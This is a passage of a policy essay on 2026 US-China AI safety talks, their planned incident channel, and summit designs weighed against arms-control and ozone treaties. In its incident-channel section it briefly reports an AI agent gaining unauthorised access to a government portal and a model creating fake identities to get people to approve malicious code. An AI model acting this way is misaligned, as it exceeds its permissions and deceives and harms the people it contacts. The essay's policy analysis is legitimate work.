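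Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing has long wanted to renegotiate them. By leaving them out, Washington gave up its most obvious bargaining tool, and China had little reason to make a burdensome safety promise without getting something in return.

Neither leader sounded ready to make promises that required sacrifice. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urges safeguards at the White House while Trump "resists curbs". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) likewise reported that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails just after officials had held the first AI dialogue. Earlier in September, he had called fears about the technology a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders suspected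 that the same warnings were meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Both governments published the outcome at the end of Xi's visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight. The two sides would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version is nearly identical, but it calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and schedules the next meeting "by" November rather than in November.

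*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) cites a White House claim that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text does not use it. Although the disagreement is trivial, it is a reason to read both governments' accounts of anything they say they have settled.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs in the agreements. It quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make the calmer relationship last.

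### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement went further than the September texts, which don't mention testing.

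In the same week, on Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department also tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump three days later, which suggests that Beijing does not make talks on AI safety conditional on access to chips. It may also mean that Beijing has too little at stake in the talks to see any point in cancelling them.

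At the leaders' summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An administration that rejects "global governance" can still accept a deal between two governments, because such a deal creates no international body and gives other countries no say over American companies.

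Accounts differ on what the two leaders agreed on in Shenzhen. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance, reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but no published text lists them. The next day, Bessent described a military understanding on CNBC: "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) took his remarks from Reuters.

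Later in the interview, Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is much weaker than the earlier version, which would cover a drone that chooses its own target and would force both armed forces to change their plans if they took it seriously. The later version forbids only something that generals are unlikely to want, since a human would be involved in launching a major operation even if software picked every target in it.

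The Chinese account includes neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asks both countries to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". China's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words in 2023. Beijing may have agreed to more in private and seen no advantage in publishing it, but it has not publicly committed to anything that Bessent described.

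Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. There is also no public sign that officials held a separate meeting for the AI dialogue due in November. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have replaced it, or officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

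### The readouts against the five marks

The table compares the official statements of September with the two accounts of Shenzhen.

| | White House, September | Beijing, September | Beijing on Shenzhen | Bessent on Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | "risks and benefits" | "risks and benefits" | "security risks" and human control | Autonomous "major military actions" |
| Promise | A dialogue and an incident channel | A dialogue and an incident channel | None, only a call for "communication and coordination" | Human involvement in military decisions |
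| Date | Next exchange "by November 2026" | Next exchange "in November 2026" | None | None |
| Marks met | One | One | None | One at most |

The September statements get their one mark for giving two named governments a task, which is to set up the channel. The November date does not count as a deadline because it was only for another meeting, and the channel has none. Neither text names a catastrophe or a dangerous capability, and neither provides for a check on progress. Bessent's account of Shenzhen could get a mark for naming a dangerous capability, if remarks in a television interview count as a text.

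By this measure the United States and China wrote less than the 27 governments in Seoul, whose ministerial statement met four of the five. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because a summit statement contains everything the governments agreed on, while a fact sheet only summarises what two governments are prepared to make public. There may be a longer, unpublished document on the incident channel. Two days before Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

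### What would the incident channel carry?

The channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on, but its published description does not define an incident. Two cases from the summer of 2026 show why the definition matters. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and in August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Neither case directly affected China. Under Bessent's original proposal, which covered national security events, Washington could reasonably have kept both to itself. If "incident" includes any system that acts against its developer's wishes, Washington should have reported both.

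An alert's usefulness would depend partly on who handles it. Diplomats led the Chinese side in Geneva, and finance and trade officials ran the talks in Manhattan. They would not be the obvious people to judge, in an emergency, whether a runaway AI agent was still copying itself. The governments could connect their technical institutes, but they have not said they will.

Another question is whether the recipient must keep the information secret and whether it may ask for details. An American developer that reports a flaw to its own government may not want Beijing to hear of it before there is a fix. Without some rule on this, the safest course for either government is to say very little.

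Both governments would also have to report on themselves. An alert might reveal that a country's best model had failed, or even that the model existed. So the governments will probably not use the channel to report embarrassing failures at home, including some of the early warnings the other side could learn most from.

The sender clearly gains from speaking up in one case. A scholar at Tsinghua University, whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina, warned that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Washington would badly want Beijing to know that it had not ordered the intrusion. An alert would be embarrassing but might prevent retaliation. For such cases, the channel is self-enforcing in Barrett's sense, so it needs no inspectors or penalties.

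The same scholar called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred narrow projects, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a mechanism for reporting incidents. These modest proposals are close to what Bessent described in New York. They also resemble the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could most safely share, although exchanging test methods is riskier.

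### Size matters less than who is in the group

Neither group supports the simple prediction that fewer members means more depth. The US-China pair is the smallest possible group, yet its public texts are vaguer than those of many larger groups. This does little to undermine the theory, because both members are reluctant, though about different things. Trump does not want limits that might slow American companies, and Xi has been more willing to call for human control than to describe what China would do to ensure it.

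Unlike the network's promises, the pair's would cover most of the world's frontier developers. An alert about a Chinese model can only come from China. Even a shallow agreement between the two could therefore reduce the risk of accidental conflict more than a deeper one among Canada, Japan and Kenya. But it would do nothing to stop a company in either country from releasing a dangerous model.

The network has been more durable than the talks between Washington and Beijing. It lost its American chair and its name, but Britain took over the coordination and the work went on. The talks had nobody to take over when Biden's officials left, and the present ones depend heavily on Xi and on Trump, who leaves office in January 2029. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness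 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

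## Can one forum have both wide membership and strong commitments?

The choice between breadth and depth is hardest when every country in a forum must endorse the same text at the same time. Several proposals for the AI summits would relax that requirement, for example by giving a core group its own agenda or letting reluctant countries promise less. Governments have tried similar designs on other subjects, and some of those designs failed badly.

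### Two tracks at one summit

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the AI summits into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the best available today. Its members would be a core group of countries, and leading AI companies would take part, perhaps only as observers. Track 2 would cover public-interest uses of AI and include many more countries. Any political declaration would come mainly from Track 1.

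A country could qualify for Track 1 through its AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over companies that build the most advanced models, its concentration of experts, or the rules it has made or is developing. Members would review these criteria periodically. Velasco and colleagues name 16 possible members: the United States, China, Britain, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates.

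They favor a small core mainly because it could reach practical agreements more easily and would not duplicate global institutions where countries with fewer resources already discuss AI more generally. The second track is meant to answer the complaint that a few rich countries are deciding for everyone. Bletchley is a partial precedent, since all the participants endorsed the Declaration there and a smaller group agreed on testing the next day.

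The proposal would help most with hosts that change the subject, as France and India did. A committee of Track 1 members would keep a multi-year agenda on advanced AI, and each host would choose the topics only for Track 2. France could then have discussed jobs and energy without dropping the thresholds promised in Seoul. But hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a host that considered catastrophic risk science fiction could still leave it out of the published text.

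Two tracks would help less when the reluctant party is a great power. The United States and China would both be in the core group, and by Underdal's reasoning, removing dozens of smaller countries doesn't strengthen a text if the least willing party remains, as the United States would have in New Delhi.

### Who would accept this division?

China would qualify on any of the criteria. The memo's many co-authors include Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and researchers from institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. Not every co-author agrees with every recommendation, but the Chinese participation suggests that the idea is respectable in Chinese policy circles. Beijing often criticises exclusive groups, but it seems to object mainly to those that exclude China. It values its permanent seat on the UN Security Council and belongs to the G20 group of large economies.

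Decision-making rules would probably matter more to Beijing than the principle. Of the 16 seats, 12 would go to the United States, its treaty allies and the EU. Members would vote on where to hold each summit, and China could expect to lose many of those votes. It might therefore insist on consensus for declarations. That would give China more power than it has now, because hosts can currently publish a text without China's agreement. Air Street Press's warning about Chinese influence inside international bodies would also apply better to a permanent core group than to the present summits.

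The countries left out would have reasons to complain. No African or Latin American country is on the list, while Spain and Italy are included even though neither has a leading developer of frontier models. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), a report on a workshop about the next summit, mentions two of the excluded countries, Brazil and Kenya, as having instructive new approaches to regulation.

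Many of these governments may care less about who negotiates thresholds than about what Track 2 offers them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Track 2 might be worth having if it provided computing power or training. If it offered only discussion, it would add little to what the United Nations already provides.

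In a July 2026 follow-up, Velasco and colleagues again argued for two tracks and found that the series still had no formal organisation.

### Starting with the willing

Amodei's coalition of democracies would start small and grow, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had recommended. A group of governments and companies took a similar step in Paris on 9 November 2026, at a meeting separate from the 2025 summit. Leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Neither the United States nor China signed, nor did any Chinese company.

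The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised to set up mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. These commitments assign tasks to named actors, and the text also mentions loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. But it sets no dates and does not provide for a review, so on a generous reading it meets two of the five marks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considered it weak.

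The Declaration shows that a small group can obtain promises from American companies without the US government. It is weakest on open-weight models. Developers "acknowledge the risk" that people will remove safeguards but do not promise to withhold any model, and the shutdown promise does not cover downloaded copies.

Seven weeks before the November text, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing before release, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. In the November text, developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed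 both texts.

The two cases involved different governments, so the comparison is loose. Still, a government gives up little by calling for action when the duties would fall on companies in other countries, and the November text had to satisfy some of those companies. A forum that leaves out the United States and China can therefore still include reluctant parties.

### When the rivals agree first

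Tegmark wants the United States and China to align their standards before other countries join. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 came about in roughly this way. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow that July and took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 countries had signed by the end of the year.

The three governments had failed for years to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would not allow as many inspections as the United States wanted. They therefore left out underground tests and banned the kinds that each side could detect from a distance.

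The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign. China called the treaty a fraud, tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. Governments did not adopt a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never come into force.

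Releasing an open-weight model is the closest AI equivalent of an atmospheric nuclear test, because everyone can see the release and anyone can download the model and test what it does. The United States and China could promise to stop releases above a severe-risk threshold without inspecting each other's laboratories, though they would first have to agree on the tests. Loss of control inside a company is more like an underground nuclear test, because outsiders may not notice it. An agreement limited to releases would not address that danger, and developers in third countries could ignore the agreement, as France and China ignored the nuclear test ban.

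### Starting with a weak promise and tightening it

A forum can also admit everyone on easy terms and add stricter commitments later. The ozone agreements are the best-known success of this approach. Governments began with the Vienna Convention, which limited no chemicals. They then tightened the rules on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, three times in seven years.

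| Year | Agreement | What rich countries had to do about CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | No limit |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Halve their use by the late 1990s |
| 1990 | London changes | End it by 2000 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen changes | End it by 1996 |

The Montreal Protocol made its controls fairly easy to tighten. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can speed up the phase-out schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the decision then binds all members without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical is harder because each country has to ratify the change.

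Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the rich countries agreed to set up a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had held out for money, and the Protocol's ban on trade with non-members gave them another reason to join. Even if Downs and colleagues were right that the original cuts demanded little, the agreement later changed.

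The Montreal Protocol also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Outsiders could detect the breach from air samples, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace.

Governments had another advantage with CFCs that they lack in AI. DuPont, the largest producer, decided in 1988 to stop making CFCs, and it could sell substitutes. A company that gives up a dangerous AI capability may have nothing equally profitable to sell instead.

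The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also started with a broad promise and no inspections, but it never added them. Its more than 185 members, including the United States, Russia and China, have promised never to develop or stockpile biological weapons. That promise is demanding on paper, but the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while a member. Members spent years negotiating a system of inspections until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

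This is partly because the Convention's members, unlike Montreal's, cannot impose new duties by vote, and partly because a weapons programme is easy to hide in an ordinary laboratory. Inspections could also expose the secrets of drug companies and defence research, which was one of Washington's objections. AI resembles biology more than ozone on both secrecy and detection, so a weak first agreement on AI is less likely to grow stronger by itself.

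Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, speaking to the UN Security Council in September 2026, suggested narrow agreements all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. But members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to develop these weapons, with or without AI, and to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. A new ban would add something only if it specified what governments must require of AI developers, and support for it would probably shrink if it did. Amodei also asked for systems of evaluation and verification, which the Convention lacks.

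### Different promises under one agreement

A forum can let members accept different obligations, as Gilligan suggested, by putting the harder ones in optional annexes. The 1973 convention on pollution from ships, for example, requires every member to accept its rules on oil and on other harmful liquids carried in bulk, but lets members decline the annexes on sewage and garbage. The United States belongs to the convention but has never joined the sewage annex.

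An AI agreement could have a short common text on catastrophic risk, with separate optional annexes on incident reporting, testing before release and open-weight models. A country that objected to the testing annex could decline it and remain in the agreement, so the others would not have to weaken the annex to keep that country. However, each government might accept only the annexes that require nothing new of it. An annex on open-weight models would achieve little if China declined it, as would one on loss of control if the United States did.

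Another way is to let each government write its own pledge. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, countries set their own emissions targets, submit new ones every five years and report on their progress. Nearly every country joined. However, the UN estimated that the first pledges would lead to roughly 3°C of warming, although the agreement aims to keep it well below 2°C. A member that misses its target faces no penalty, and the United States has left the agreement twice.

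AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments already set their own risk thresholds. Governments could do the same through a public register. Participants in a workshop described by the Global Network Initiative wanted a register with named owners and timelines for each commitment, along with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. A register would stop the vaguest use of "as appropriate", because every government would have to write down what it considered appropriate.

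Such pledges could easily be specific but shallow. China might promise to enforce rules it has already adopted, and the United States to continue its voluntary testing. Outsiders would at least know what each had promised, which the New Delhi Declaration does not make clear. Pledges also leave rivals free to match each other's weak commitments, so they suit incident reporting better than measures that would slow a race.

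### Leaving breadth to the United Nations

The summits would not need to be broad if another forum were. Velasco and colleagues suggest that the summits concentrate on advanced AI and stay in regular contact with the UN, which has two new AI bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member scientific panel.

Banking supervision offers a precedent. In 1974 central bankers from a small group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee, whose standards have no legal force. More than 100 countries eventually adopted its 1988 rules on how much capital banks should hold, and China joined the Committee in 2009. The International Monetary Fund, which has almost universal membership, helps assess how well countries supervise their banks. The system spread partly because banks wanted access to the main financial centres. However, the crisis of 2008 showed that the small group's rules had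 been too weak.

The UN Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue has no power to set obligations. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The main themes in the co-chairs' summary of what participants said included the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children.

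Judging by the consultations before the Dialogue's session, a universal forum tends to favour building countries' AI capacity over safety. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to put capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Participants in a discussion they summarise found the Dialogue broadly encouraging but abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

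The scientific panel may prove more useful for depth. Its preliminary report covered security as well as development, and warned that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind what the agents can do. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The ozone agreements relied on regular expert reviews of this kind, which fed into meetings that could change the rules. The AI panel, however, has a three-year term and reports to a Dialogue with no power to change rules.

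A White House adviser spoke in Geneva about adoption and economic growth. China was more active in building its own institutions. At another UN meeting that week, a Chinese government institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western country had signed, and they saw the agreement as more about optics than clear commitments.

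The two governments sounded much further apart at the Security Council on 23 September, where China called for shared global governance and the United States rejected international controls (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua account, reports that Michael Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause. It also quotes a Russian diplomat who wanted controls decided nationally and any dialogue to rest on consensus. A consensus rule would give the UN the lowest-common-denominator problem at its most severe.

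The UN could still do some groundwork for smaller groups. At the same meeting, Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident. The United States and China have not published one for their own alert channel. A definition doesn't restrict anyone's models, so a large forum might agree on one. Two rivals could then use it without either accepting the other's wording.

### What Switzerland has planned for 2027

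The next AI summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The Swiss Federal Council's August press release, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), also names Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate for the summit. The release mentions neither catastrophic risk nor a core group of countries.

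Switzerland has not announced that it will adopt any of these designs. In May its officials said the format and scope were still open, and that they were considering how to make the series more permanent without duplicating the UN Dialogue. They also stressed the participation of people and companies from developing countries. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, promised in *From New Delhi to Geneva* to build on all four earlier summits and bring existing forums together.

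Velasco and colleagues recommend that summit hosts coordinate with each other, and Switzerland has taken a small step that resembles this. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* reports that the Swiss president looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. However, the full proposal from Velasco and colleagues might have kept the summit out of Geneva, because only Track 1 members could host and Switzerland is not among the 16 suggested members.

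The G20, which already includes the United States, China and most of the other large economies, could produce something closer to Track 1. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the group. G20 leaders' declarations normally require consensus, so both Trump and Xi would need to accept the wording, or Burnham would have to publish the agreement without the group's name.
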